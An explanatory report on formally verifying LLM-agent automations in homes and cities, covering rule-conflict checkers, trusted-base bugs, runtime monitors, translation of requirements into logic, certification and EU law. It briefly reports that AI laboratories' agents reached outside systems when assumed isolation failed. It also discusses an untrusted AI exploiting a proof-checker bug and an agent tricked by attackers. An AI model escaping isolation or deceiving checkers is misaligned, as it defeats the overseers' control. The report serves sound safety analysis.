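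F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of conflicting rules found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect score is 1. The same LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, did the analysis each time:

| What the LLM received | Conflicting rules found (of 88) | False alarms (of 115 harmless rules) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rules | 42 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Graph with physical effects | 70 | 20 | 0.79 |
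| Graph and seven worked examples | 79 | 0 | 0.95 |

The seven examples helped much less without the graph, raising the score only to 0.66. Even after seeing examples of conflicts, an LLM can't find one that depends on the vacuum passing the sensor unless its input includes that fact. The researchers also rebuilt an older formal checker that looks only for contradictory commands. It found 38 of the 88 rules but missed all 50 whose conflicts arise through physical effects.

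The score of 0.95 is probably too favourable. The researchers chose four of the seven examples to correct the kinds of false alarm the LLM had been raising, then tested it on the same set of apartments. It raised no false alarms in that test, but they acknowledge that it is likely to raise some in real homes. Even with the examples, the LLM missed nine conflicting rules, so a clean result from SHACR is not a guarantee like Knox's. SHACR's test of a finished repair is also narrow, because it only looks for contradictory commands to a shared device. The three rules in the vacuum example command three different things, so the test couldn't show whether a repair had worked.

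The graph is a model too, and it can be wrong. SHACR fills in the physical links from device documentation and the text of the rules, and neither contains information about whether this vacuum can get over the hallway doorstep. If a resident turns the sensor to face the other way, the link is out of date.

### Effects that pass through heat and light

In *IOTCOM*, Alhanahnah, Stevens and colleagues describe a coarser model that doesn't need a separate map of each home. They define physical channels such as temperature, light and motion, and list the sensors that detect changes in each channel and the devices that can cause them. For temperature, the sensors are thermometers and the devices are switches, thermostats and ovens.

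IoTCOM links two rules if the first commands a device that can change a physical channel, such as temperature, and the second responds to a sensor on that channel. The formal analyser Alloy then searches for chains of linked rules that violate a requirement. In one example, a malicious app switches the house to "home" mode while the resident is out. A second app responds by turning on the heater, and when the room warms up, a third app opens the window of the empty house.

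The channels don't record the size or direction of a change. IoTCOM assumes that every switch can change the temperature, even a lamp's, because a switch might control a heater. It also links "heater on" to rules that respond to cold as well as rules that respond to heat. MenShen avoids such errors by using rates of change, but someone has to supply those rates for each home.

Alhanahnah and colleagues checked 30 random groups of six apps by hand. IoTCOM found 94.92% of the real violations, but only 47.86% of its reports were correct. They attribute the incorrect reports partly to ambiguous device names on IFTTT and list the coarse channels as a separate source of error.

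A missing link is more dangerous than an unnecessary one, because the checker then passes an unsafe home, while an unnecessary link causes false alarms that waste a household's time. IoTCOM's motion channel includes only switches as possible causes of movement, so IoTCOM could find the vacuum's route to the door only if the platform treated the vacuum as a switch.

### A window opened by hand

Knox checks every order of commands but does not model physical channels. Menezes and colleagues assume that the hub and the devices never fail and that a device's state changes only when it receives a command. One of their sample requirements is that the air conditioning must be off whenever the window is open.

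Knox approves a routine that closes a motorised window and then turns on the air conditioning, because the window is closed after each command. It would do no harm if a resident had opened the window by hand before the routine started, since Knox's basic version allows for any initial state and the routine closes the window first. But if she opens it after the routine has finished, the window is open while the air conditioning is on. This violates the requirement without any routine running, and Knox's model has no step for changes made outside a routine.

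If a supplier added the resident to the model as a routine that may open the window at any time, Knox would rightly reject the home, since no automation can stop a person from opening a window. The household would need a weaker requirement, such as the air conditioning turning off within a minute of the window opening. Safron, Knox's language for requirements, can't express such a time limit.

The assumption that nothing fails also matters, but only for some failures. If the hub loses power halfway through its routines and the devices stay as they are, the requirements still hold, because Knox has checked every point between commands. A lost command is worse, because if "close window" never reaches the window, the hub still turns on the air conditioning with the window open. The hub could wait for each device to confirm a command before sending the next one, but it would then depend on the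 confirmation being true.

### Correct decisions from false beliefs

The presence flag in the vacuum example is a belief that somebody is home. The vacuum made that belief false, although the hub followed its rules correctly. Similarly, an engineer could prove that an agent unlocks the door only when it believes a resident is outside. If the door camera mistakes a stranger for a resident once in 1,000 visits, and 20 strangers call each week, the agent will let in about one stranger a year without violating the proved property.

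Requiring a second check, such as whether the resident's phone is nearby, would help. If the phone check wrongly accepts one stranger in 100, and the two checks' errors are independent, both will fail about once in 100,000 visits, or once in 96 years. But the errors are not independent if the stranger walks up just behind the resident's son, who is carrying the resident's phone.

An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how software in a city service can cause harm when it misinterprets an event. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Exponent, an engineering firm that took part in Cruise's inquiry, found that the taxi's software had misread the collision as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull over after such an impact, so it dragged her about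 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

Pulling out of traffic after a minor crash is sensible if nobody is under the car. A verifier that checked only the decision would have approved it, because the software had classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had published no proof for this behaviour, so the accident doesn't refute one, but it does show why engineers should write down what a response assumes. They could then have tried to check that nobody was under the taxi before letting it move again.

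### Bugs around verified programs

Even a model that describes the surroundings accurately may not match the program that runs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent with one another, as the servers behind a city's traffic control might. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing it. Some could crash a server or make it return wrong results.

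The location of the bugs matters more than their number. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes the researchers as saying that they found bugs in the specifications, in the auxiliary tools, and in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to its operating system. They found none in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching. The proofs had apparently worked, and the errors were in the parts that the proofs assumed were correct.

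*Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, gives examples of this trusted base. A verified program relies on an unverified operating system to send its messages, and its specification may promise too much or too little. Suppose a hub is proven to send each "unlock" command at most once. If the operating system resends a message that seems lost, the lock may open again after the resident has closed the door. Isolation from the internet is another such assumption. In 2026, AI laboratories' agents reached outside systems when the isolation the laboratories had assumed did not hold.

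The trusted base also includes hardware. The courier check does not unlock the door when the alarm is on, but a faulty memory chip could change the stored value from "on" to "off". Driverless trains in Paris use a coded processor to detect such errors. It attaches a check code to each value, so that a hardware error will almost certainly produce an invalid code and stop the train.

Lean (2026), a presentation from the website of the Lean theorem prover, reports that an AI system converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, to Lean and proved the converted version correct. The theorem states that compressing any data up to a chosen maximum size and then decompressing it returns the original. It doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that the program's own compressor didn't produce.

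kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when a programmer fuzzed the verified version. According to a passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes from the post, 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code, a remarkable result for a program of this type. The programmer did find two bugs outside the area that the proofs covered. One let an attacker stop the program from working, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. It was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

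A proof checker such as Lean can also have bugs. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, described a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the next version's release candidate includes a fix.

Amazon's proofs about its Cedar rules are also in Lean. The bug is no reason to think they are wrong, because an engineer who wants a correct proof is unlikely to exploit it by accident. The bug is more serious for the proposal to let an untrusted AI supply its own proofs, because the checker must then resist deliberate deception. A supplier can reduce the risk by running each proof through several checkers. Independent Lean checkers exist in different programming languages, and they are unlikely to contain the same mistake unless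 they share the faulty part.

### When an update voids the proof

A proof covers one version of a program. Suppose the maker of the heating controller issues an update that saves battery power by reading the thermometer every hour instead of every half-hour. The proof assumes that the room loses up to 3.6°C an hour with the heater off. A room at 19.5°C could then reach 15.9°C before the next reading, so the proof that it stays above 16°C no longer holds.

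The room is still safe. The 3.6°C-an-hour figure applies to a room at 26°C, and a finer calculation shows that a room at 19.5°C cools only to 16.7°C in an hour, even when it is −10°C outside. But if another update lengthens the interval to 90 minutes, the room can fall to 15.4°C. The supplier can't tell the harmless update from the dangerous one until somebody redoes the calculation.

Rechecking larger systems after a change takes considerable work. In *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, Wilcox, Anton and colleagues (2016) describe a large proof about keeping several computers consistent and call reverification "inevitable". Their project used Verdi, one of the three systems in which Fonseca and colleagues later found bugs. Home automations are much easier to recheck because Knox already tests every new routine with the stored ones. Removing a routine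 needs no new check, since it can't make a safe set unsafe.

Replacing an LLM voids only some guarantees. The proof of a lock's check still holds. ProbGuard's estimated probabilities may no longer hold, because the new LLM may behave differently in the same situations, so the supplier would need new recordings. SHACR's scores with Claude Sonnet 4 don't carry over to the replacement model.

A hub can detect that a program has changed by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the version that the proof covers and comparing it with the installed version's fingerprint each time the program starts. If they differ, the hub can keep the old version or restrict what the new one may do. This check doesn't detect changes in the home or city, such as a resident moving a sofa so that the vacuum passes a different sensor, or roadworks closing a lane.

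### Deriving a monitor from the proof

Supporters of formal guarantees want a monitor to check the proof's assumptions during operation. Zou, who favours broader safety arguments, also wants a deployed system to keep checking whether the conditions under which it was originally validated still hold, and to work out what any change means for safety.

ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2014, derives a monitor from the formal model by logical proof. The monitor checks whether any behaviour of the model could lead from each measurement to the next. If none could, the real system has departed from the model. If every step passes, what was proved about the model also holds for the system's behaviour so far, as long as the measurements are right.

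The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, includes a second controller that can take over after such a departure. A complex controller, which could be an LLM agent, normally runs the service. A small program monitors the state of the system and switches to a simple, verified controller while that controller can still prevent a violation.

For the air conditioning, the monitor can simply compare the window sensor's reading with the last command the hub sent, because Knox assumes that the window moves only on command. If the command was "close" and the sensor reads "open", the assumption has failed and the hub turns off the air conditioning. This meets the weaker requirement, with a short delay, for any opening that the sensor detects.

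The heated room has no window sensor, so its monitor has to infer the open window from the temperature. The thermometer may be wrong by 0.5°C at each reading, which adds up to 1°C of uncertainty to the difference between two readings. The proof's bounds on heating and heat loss then give these limits:

| Over half an hour | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the room that the model allows | +0.7 to +2.5°C | −1.8 to 0°C |
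| Change in the reading that the monitor accepts | −0.3 to +3.5°C | −2.8 to +1.0°C |

Suppose it is −10°C outside, the thermometer reads 20°C, and the room is actually 19.5°C. The heater switches off, and a resident immediately opens the window, which triples the rate of heat loss. Half an hour later the room is at 15.4°C. The reading has fallen by at least 4°C, so the monitor raises the alarm, but the room dropped below 16°C almost five minutes earlier.

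The supplier can fix this with a thermometer accurate to 0.1°C that the controller and the monitor both read every ten minutes. In the model, the room now loses at most 0.6°C between readings when the heater is off. Each reading can be off by 0.1°C, so the monitor accepts a measured fall of up to 0.8°C. An open window cools the room by more than 1.4°C in ten minutes. If the resident opens the window between two readings, the next reading may not show a large enough fall, but the one after it will. In normal operation the room is still above 18°C by then.

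The hub then switches to the safe mode, in which a second heater with its own thermostat adds another 3°C an hour. With both heaters on and the window open, the temperature settles at −10 + 8/0.3, or about 16.7°C. The room therefore stays above 16°C all night, and the thermostat prevents it from overheating if the resident closes the window.

This monitor would not detect a thermometer stuck at 21°C. The controller would leave the heater off, and the monitor's limits allow a constant reading while the heater is off, so the room could cool to freezing without an alarm. A second thermometer in another part of the room would reveal the fault, unless the same fault affected both.

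The monitor would also fail to detect a window left open on a mild evening. At 15°C outside, even three times the normal heat loss is within the range that the proof allows. The home would still meet the temperature requirement, but a burglar could climb in or a toddler could fall out. The monitor checks only the assumptions behind this proof, which concerns only temperature.

The safe mode also depends on assumptions. The second heater must work, and a power cut must not have stopped both heaters. Cruise's taxi was moving out of traffic as its own fallback when it dragged the pedestrian along the road.

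## Whether the specification says what people meant

A service with an accurate model and a valid proof can still do harm if its specification doesn't match what people wanted. A requirement may be missing, written wrongly, or in conflict with another.

Suppose a care robot's specification requires it to remind a resident to take her heart tablets at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., but nobody included a requirement to skip the reminder if she has already taken them. One evening the robot reminds her after she has taken her tablets, and she takes a second dose. No verifier would report a fault, because the robot met every requirement.

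A small slip can reverse a requirement. If someone writes the kitchen rule G(oven → fan) as G(fan → oven), the formula allows the oven to run without the fan, which is the danger the household wanted to prevent. It also forbids running the fan alone, which is harmless.

Other formulas are too strict. Menezes and colleagues intend their rule about the outdoor camera and its lights to apply only at night, but Safron can't refer to time, so the rule also requires a light at noon. Adding a daylight sensor to the rule wouldn't help, because Knox would use the sensor's worst-case state, darkness, and still reject a daytime routine that runs the camera without a light.

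### The air conditioner and the bleach

Requirements can also be sensible one at a time and clash when combined. Menezes and colleagues give the example of a home with two rules:

- If the air conditioner is on, the window is closed.
- If somebody is cleaning the counters with bleach, the window is open.

They use it to criticise APEX, an earlier system that makes a command's preconditions true before carrying it out. Suppose a cleaning robot is using bleach with the window open when a resident asks for the air conditioner. APEX closes the window and turns on the air conditioner, which traps the fumes in the kitchen. APEX applies the bleach rule, which requires an open window, only when cleaning starts. But the rule also implies that if the window is closed, nobody is using bleach, so APEX should have checked the rule before closing the window.

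Knox's feasibility check asks an SMT solver whether at least one state of the home satisfies all the rules. For these two rules, the possibilities are:

| Air conditioner | Bleach in use | Window positions that satisfy both rules |
|---|---|---|
| off | no | open or closed |
| on | no | closed |
| off | yes | open |
| on | yes | none |

The rules pass the check because the home can satisfy them by, for example, leaving the air conditioner off and not cleaning. The check would fail only if every row contained "none", so it doesn't reveal that the household can't cool the kitchen and bleach the counters at the same time. To find that conflict, a supplier has to add "the air conditioner is on and bleach is in use" as a constraint and run the solver again. With 30 activities, the supplier would have 435 pairs to test, and some conflicts may appear only among three or more activities.

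Knox's check on routines would catch APEX's mistake if the robot's cleaning were part of the model. After the command "close window", Knox would assume that the robot was using bleach and report a violation. A routine that stopped the robot before closing the window would pass, even though the fumes would remain, because the rule covers only cleaning. The household should have written a rule about fumes, or about the half-hour after cleaning, which Safron can't express.

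### How accurately LLMs translate requirements

Few residents can write temporal logic, so an LLM may have to translate their requirements. Dantas and colleagues cite a figure of 24.8% to 34.2% correct translations, which comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). In that study, LLMs read descriptions of three simple tasks (stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles) and wrote each starting position and goal in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A program then tested whether the result described the same problem as a reference version, even if it was written differently.

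GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, and planning software could solve 94.4% of its problems, but only 24.8% matched the descriptions it was given. The best model, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2% after training on the task. Many of the errors came from labelling objects with types that two of the tasks didn't use, so the low scores partly reflect failure to follow the required format.

Newer models do much better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested about 60 problems from the same benchmark and gave each model up to two chances to correct its answer:

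| Model | Correct without a worked example | Correct with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The older range is therefore no longer a fair estimate for leading models on these tasks. But even a model that answers 60 out of 60 correctly could have an error rate of almost 5%. If a household had ten requirements, each with an independent 5% chance of mistranslation, the chance of at least one wrong formula would be about 40%.

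The tests were also easier than a home would be. Rosa and colleagues supplied a correct description of the possible actions, and the texts were already close in structure to PDDL. On problems involving time or quantities, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 matched the reference exactly in only 7% to 25% of cases. A version that differs from the reference may be equally good, so the true accuracy is unknown. These problems matter for homes because many requirements include a deadline or a temperature.

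Asking another LLM to check the translation may not help much. When Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs by hand, they agreed with their LLM critic on 13. The critic had accepted three wrong translations and rejected eight correct ones. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini as the critic, so a stronger model might do better.

People also ask for things that a formal language can't express. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals, mostly from colleagues who had never used PDDL. Half were impossible to express with the terms available. Six models from 2025 gave the right answer for 92% to 96% of the goals, but each invented a formula for two to four of the 45 impossible ones. These formulas made up roughly half of all the errors. Balyo and his colleagues work for a company that uses planning software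 to test video games, and they chose the goals for that purpose. In a home, an LLM might similarly turn "keep Dad comfortable" into a thermostat rule without telling the family what it left out.

Temporal logic is closer to what a safety requirement needs, but the evidence on it comes from an older model. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave a formula with the right meaning in 8.3% of cases, or 14.7% after seeing five examples. GPT-4o often used the wrong names or made them up. A formula about `front_door_shut` is grammatical, but it doesn't protect a home whose lock signal is named `front_door_locked`.

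A grammar check can't detect an error of meaning, because it compares the formula only with the rules of the language, not with what the resident meant. A model checker can't detect one either, so a plan that passes may give what Dantas and colleagues call false assurance.

### Tools that ask what you meant

One way to reduce these errors is to question the person who wrote the requirement. *CitySpec* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents an assistant that does this for city officials. An official types a requirement in English, and the assistant converts it into a formula and checks for missing or ambiguous information. For example, a requirement that vehicles must not idle near schools lacks a distance and a time limit. According to *CitySpec with Shield* (2023), the assistant helps the official refine the text until the city's monitor can accept it.

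Chen and colleagues used more than 1,500 requirements from over 100 cities to build the translation model. Its accuracy on whole sentences rose from 59.02% to 86.64%. At the higher rate, a city with 1,000 requirements would still have about 134 wrong translations to find.

*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates vague requirements from ambiguous ones. "Turn the heating down soon" is vague because it gives no time or temperature, so the tool asks for them. An ambiguous requirement has two or more plausible meanings, so the tool writes several possible formulas, translates them back into English and asks the user about the parts that differ. It detected 90.9% of such problems on average, and human evaluators judged that it clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements.

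The paper's own worked example shows how an error can survive this process. The user wants a signal x₂ to decrease for 30 seconds if another signal, x₁, exceeds 0.2 at some time between 10 and 150 seconds. When asked, the user explains that the decrease is 0.5 and that the 30 seconds start when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The tool then produces

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

In signal temporal logic, the formula's interval [0,30] counts from the start of the run, not from the moment x₁ exceeds 0.2. Suppose x₁ is a smoke reading and x₂ is the gas flow to a stove. If the smoke reading first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the user wants less gas from 100 to 130 seconds, but the formula limits the gas only during the first 30 seconds. The stove could burn at full power during the smoke and still satisfy the formula. The formula also requires a flow below 0.5, although the user asked for a decrease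 of 0.5.

The mistake came in the final translation, after the user had answered both questions. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows why the user should also see what the finished formula allows. A tool could describe a case in which smoke appears at 100 seconds and the gas stays on. A resident can judge whether that is acceptable without reading any logic.

Cedar's analysis looks for suspicious rules instead of questioning their author. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an article by Amazon's cloud division, gives examples from online retail that carry over easily to a front door:

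- A rule lets in a visitor whose role is both "courier" and "cleaner". If each visitor has only one role, the rule can never apply, and its author probably meant "or".
- A rule allows unlocking when the alarm is on or off, so it always applies.
- A rule lets the cleaner in on Tuesdays, but another forbids all visitors on weekdays and cancels it.
- An update changes "unless the alarm is on" to "unless the alarm is on and it is night". The extra condition looks stricter, but the door can now open at noon with the alarm on.

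The analysis shows that the updated rule allows more than the old one, and the household has to decide whether it wanted that. When an LLM writes the rules, Cedar also rejects names that don't exist in the system. This would catch an invented sensor, but not a rule that names the back door instead of the front. AWS reports that returning these errors to the LLM makes its rules significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

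The tools catch different faults:

| Tool | Missing requirement | Wrongly written requirement | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox's feasibility check | No | Only if it makes the rules impossible to satisfy | Only if no state satisfies all the rules |
| CitySpec and ClarifySTL | No, only missing details | Vague or ambiguous wording | Not their purpose |
| Cedar's analysis | No | Rules that always or never apply, and unknown names | Rules that cancel each other |

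None of them would have found the missing rule about the heart tablets. A supplier has to look for such gaps by studying how people use the service and what could hurt them. It can then include standard requirements with the product, as Menezes and colleagues suggest, so households don't have to think of every danger themselves.

### What ordinary users understand

A tool's questions and counterexamples help only if the user understands them. Bu and colleagues tested volunteers, most of whom couldn't find the conflicts in a room's automation rules. The researchers supplied the requirements, so the test didn't show whether the volunteers could write them or notice a wrong one. Menezes and colleagues also argue, citing several studies, that novices often misunderstand automations that run at the same time.

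There is some evidence that checking tools help. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of VeriPlan, which applies model checking to plans written by an LLM. The study's 12 participants made better plans and were more satisfied when they had the model checker. Twelve people are too few to show how well the approach would work for residents in general, including an older person who has to approve a change to her door lock.

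Knox identifies the commands that break a rule, but the user still has to decide whether to change the commands or the rule. The SmartThings user who wanted an alarm when there was no water under his Christmas tree needed to change the rule. Someone who doesn't understand Knox's report may delete a useful rule to make the warning disappear.

### Whose requirements count

Some conflicts remain even when everyone understands the rules. Suppose a landlord pays for the heating and requires the room to stay at or below 20°C, while a tenant with a baby wants at least 21°C whenever the tenant is home. An SMT solver can detect that these rules conflict, but it can't determine whether the landlord's money or the baby's comfort matters more, because neither rule contains that information.

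The supplier could give one person priority, or assign weights to the requirements as CityResolver does. But somebody has to choose the weights, and different weights can reverse the result. If the system gives priority to whoever set up the account, it settles the dispute without anyone discussing it.

A solver also can't detect a conflict with a requirement that nobody has entered. A carer may want the front door locked all night because her father has dementia and might wander outside, but he may want to sit in the garden when he can't sleep. If only the carer uses the app, the specification is consistent and the proof succeeds. The supplier could reduce this risk by recording who proposed each requirement and asking everyone it affects, although the father may find it hard to explain what he wants.

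City departments have similar disputes, but laws and official procedures settle some of them. One regulation that Ma and colleagues collected lets New York's emergency vehicles disregard four traffic rules. A specification without this exception would treat lawful ambulance driving as a violation. Where no such exception exists, officials have to choose, as they do with CityResolver. Ma and colleagues' monitoring tool also lets residents enter their own requirements, such as a preferred level of air quality, but in the published example residents use the results only to plan a journey.

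### Why write the requirements down?

Supporters of formal verification reply that people can at least inspect and correct a written specification. An instruction such as "keep my father safe" leaves an LLM to decide whether he may go into the garden at night. A rule that locks the door from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. may be wrong, but his family can see what it forbids, argue about it and change it. They can then check the new rule against all the others before it takes effect.

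This reply is strong where people can read the rule or see clear examples of its effects. It also partly applies to missing requirements, because a fire officer reading the list can notice that nobody has mentioned smoke. But inspection takes time and skill that many households don't have. A supplier could pay experts to review a standard set of rules once for thousands of homes, but it would still have to ask each family what it wants for the garden door.

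## What certification would require and who would pay for it

Even if experts have reviewed a standard set of rules, a family has only the supplier's word that the review was good. With certification, an independent body checks the system against published requirements. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. A proof can support that assessment, but the certifier has to decide what the proof must cover, and the law has to specify who pays if the service still fails.

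### A certificate for one flat

Suppose an LLM agent runs the heating and the front-door lock in a flat where one adult lives. The agent sets the target temperature, and a simple controller switches the heater on and off, as in the earlier example of the room that had to stay between 16 and 26°C. The proof for that room used a target of 20°C, but the same calculation works for any target from 18.5 to 23°C, so the agent can choose freely within that range. A small program checks every unlock command.

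In the table, "available" means that a supplier could produce the item now with published methods, and "partial" means that those methods cover only some of it.

| Part of the certificate | Contents for this flat | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The listed boiler, lock and sensors; an adult who can open the door by hand; no use as a fire alarm or carer | Available |
| Specification | The room stays between 16 and 26°C; the door unlocks from outside only after a confirmed code, and then within 30 seconds; it always opens by hand from inside | Partial |
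| Assumptions | Greatest heat loss; thermometer error; no other app can open the lock | Partial |
| Proofs about the controller and the unlock check | The temperature stays in range; the check refuses every forbidden command | Available |
| Proof about the LLM's own decisions | The agent never tries to let a stranger in | Missing |
| Test evidence | Months of use in real homes; attempts by hired attackers to trick the agent | Partial |
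| Monitoring | A program that compares readings with the model; a second heater that takes over | Available |
| Rules for updates | Changes that void the certificate; a new check before each version runs | Partial |
| Who answers for failure | A company that compensates the resident, whichever part failed | Partial |

The specification is only partly available because tools can find contradictions and vague wording but can't show that it is complete. A supplier can easily write down the assumptions, but somebody has to confirm them in each flat. The test evidence is partial because published studies of agents that control household devices mostly used simulated homes. Rechecking the system after an update is only partly practical because a computer can repeat a proof overnight, but the trials take months to repeat.

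The unlock check works whatever the LLM decides, so the missing proof about the LLM matters less. A bigger gap is that no public body appears to issue this kind of certificate for an LLM agent in a home.

### Starting from how people get licences

Fisher and colleagues' proposed framework would help such a body decide what to ask for. It divides an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers. In the reactions layer, the system responds directly to its surroundings, as when the controller switches the heater. In the rules layer, it follows written rules, such as the one about the door code. The principles layer is for situations where no rule exists or where following the rule would do harm. If smoke fills the hall at 3 a.m. and a firefighter outside has no code, the agent needs a principle for deciding whether to open the door.

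Model checking suits the rules layer, and engineers can analyse and simulate the reactions layer. Fisher and colleagues found a few uses of formal methods for the principles layer, but no proposals for testing it. A supplier can reduce this problem by turning foreseeable emergencies into rules, such as having the smoke alarm release the lock. Fisher and colleagues consider runtime checks the most suitable method for assistants that control things like door locks, and this fits the design of the flat.

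The framework starts with the people who do the job now. The certifier identifies requirements by looking at what their licence tests, what abilities everyone takes for granted, which laws apply and when breaking them is justified, and whether the equipment was designed for human hands and reaction times. Nobody needs a licence to lock a door, so most requirements for the flat come from abilities people take for granted. A caretaker knows without training that pipes may freeze if the heating is off during a January holiday. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a pilot, who would notice if a wing came off although no rule requires checking for both wings.

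They also warn that a written exam works for people but not for software that can memorise the answers without being able to apply them. This is a particular concern with LLMs, so a certifier should test the agent on scenarios it hasn't seen.

Regulators would have to supply more detail than they do now. They should specify how busy a system will be, as well as what it must and must not do. An air traffic system could prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft. Similarly, the agent could keep out every stranger by never unlocking the door, but the 30-second limit in the certificate rules this out. Some existing standards are too vague to check. BS 8611, a British standard on robot ethics, covers ways to reduce risks to an acceptable level, but translating it into logic cannot determine what level is acceptable.

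The framework is less convincing about combinations of devices. Fisher and colleagues rate the potential harm of a robot vacuum cleaner as "none" and report that many people think verification isn't worth the effort. But in the apartment where a vacuum set off a motion sensor, the front door unlocked as a result. Fisher and colleagues do recognise the underlying problem, that certifiers usually assume a finite, fixed list of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand. A resident can add to that list by buying a new device.

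### Technical standards for trains and for boilers

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends formal methods at every safety level except the lowest. Its European railway counterpart, CENELEC 50128, highly recommends them at the top two levels, so a supplier that leaves them out has to justify its alternative. Because of the cost of formal proof, railway suppliers normally use it only for the most critical functions, mainly signalling and braking.

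In aviation, the DO-333 standard explains how suppliers can use formal methods as evidence for certification. Luckcuck and Farrell, who research the verification of autonomous robots, wrote around 2021 that discussions with regulators in some other sectors were only beginning. They argue that regulators need to understand both what autonomous systems can do and what a formal result means. In a talk the same year, Fisher noted that practical tests of the whole system often give users and regulators more confidence than a proof does, even though the tests cover far fewer cases.

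The standards for home devices cover narrower matters. ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for the security of connected consumer products, prohibits shared default passwords and calls for makers to keep software up to date. IEC 60730, for household controls, requires a boiler's burner control to detect its own faults, because a failure could cause an explosion. Neither standard requires evidence about what an agent will decide. The burner control still makes the flat easier to certify. Because it prevents an explosion whatever the agent requests, the new certificate can rely on it and cover only the room temperature.

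### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act places most of its safety duties on "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Service | Position in EU law | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety component in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | High-risk under the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
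| AI safety component of a lift or gas appliance that requires outside assessment | High-risk under the AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Care robot or other machinery | Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add AI requirements | Additions apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless train | Mainly railway law | Depends on railway law |
| LLM agent for heating and locks in one flat | Probably not high-risk | – |

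Much depends on the term "safety component", which the Omnibus redefined. AI that only assists users, saves energy or adds convenience doesn't have a safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. An LLM agent that retimes traffic signals to shorten queues could therefore qualify if a bad command could cause a crash. If separate equipment prevents conflicting green lights, the city has a better argument that the agent isn't a safety component.

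A door lock protects property, so the agent in the flat might meet the definition. Even then, it would be high-risk only if it fell under one of the Act's listed uses or was part of a regulated product that requires outside assessment. Most home agents will probably meet neither condition.

The Act's duties include risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring after sale. A supplier that follows the official European standards is legally presumed to comply, so a proof would count towards that presumption only if one of those standards recognised it. The European Union also lets a supplier keep selling a high-risk model without meeting the new duties if the model was on the market before the deadline and its design doesn't change significantly. A city supplier that replaces an old LLM with a safer one may therefore have to meet all the duties at once, which gives it a reason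 to keep the old one.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the flat more directly. It lists smart locks and general-purpose home assistants as "important" products, whose makers can assess compliance themselves only if they follow recognised standards or certification schemes. Makers must ship secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. As adopted in 2024, the Act required them to report exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026 and to meet the other duties from December 2027. For a high-risk system, meeting these security requirements also counts towards the AI Act's security requirements.

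The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers products such as care robots and requires outside assessment if a self-learning system performs a safety function. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, record its safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct it at any time. A proof that a robot never enters the bathroom would be good evidence that it stays within its movement space.

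None of these laws requires a formal proof or gives a supplier specific credit for one. The same is true of Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which rates home devices on four levels. The lowest level requires basics such as unique default passwords, and the highest adds penetration tests by a laboratory.

### Compensation when something goes wrong

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. If a fault in the heating agent lets a pipe freeze and burst, the resident has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume a defect if the resident shows that one is likely and the technology makes it too difficult to prove. If several makers are liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppliers can't exclude this liability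 in their terms, so a notice that automations are for convenience only wouldn't by itself defeat her claim.

A proof could help the company show that the controller did what it was designed to do. It wouldn't help if the pipe froze because the flat lost heat faster than the model assumed, since the court asks what safety people are entitled to expect. The Directive covers injury and damaged or destroyed property, so a resident whose belongings were stolen after the agent unlocked the door may have to rely on national law or her insurance.

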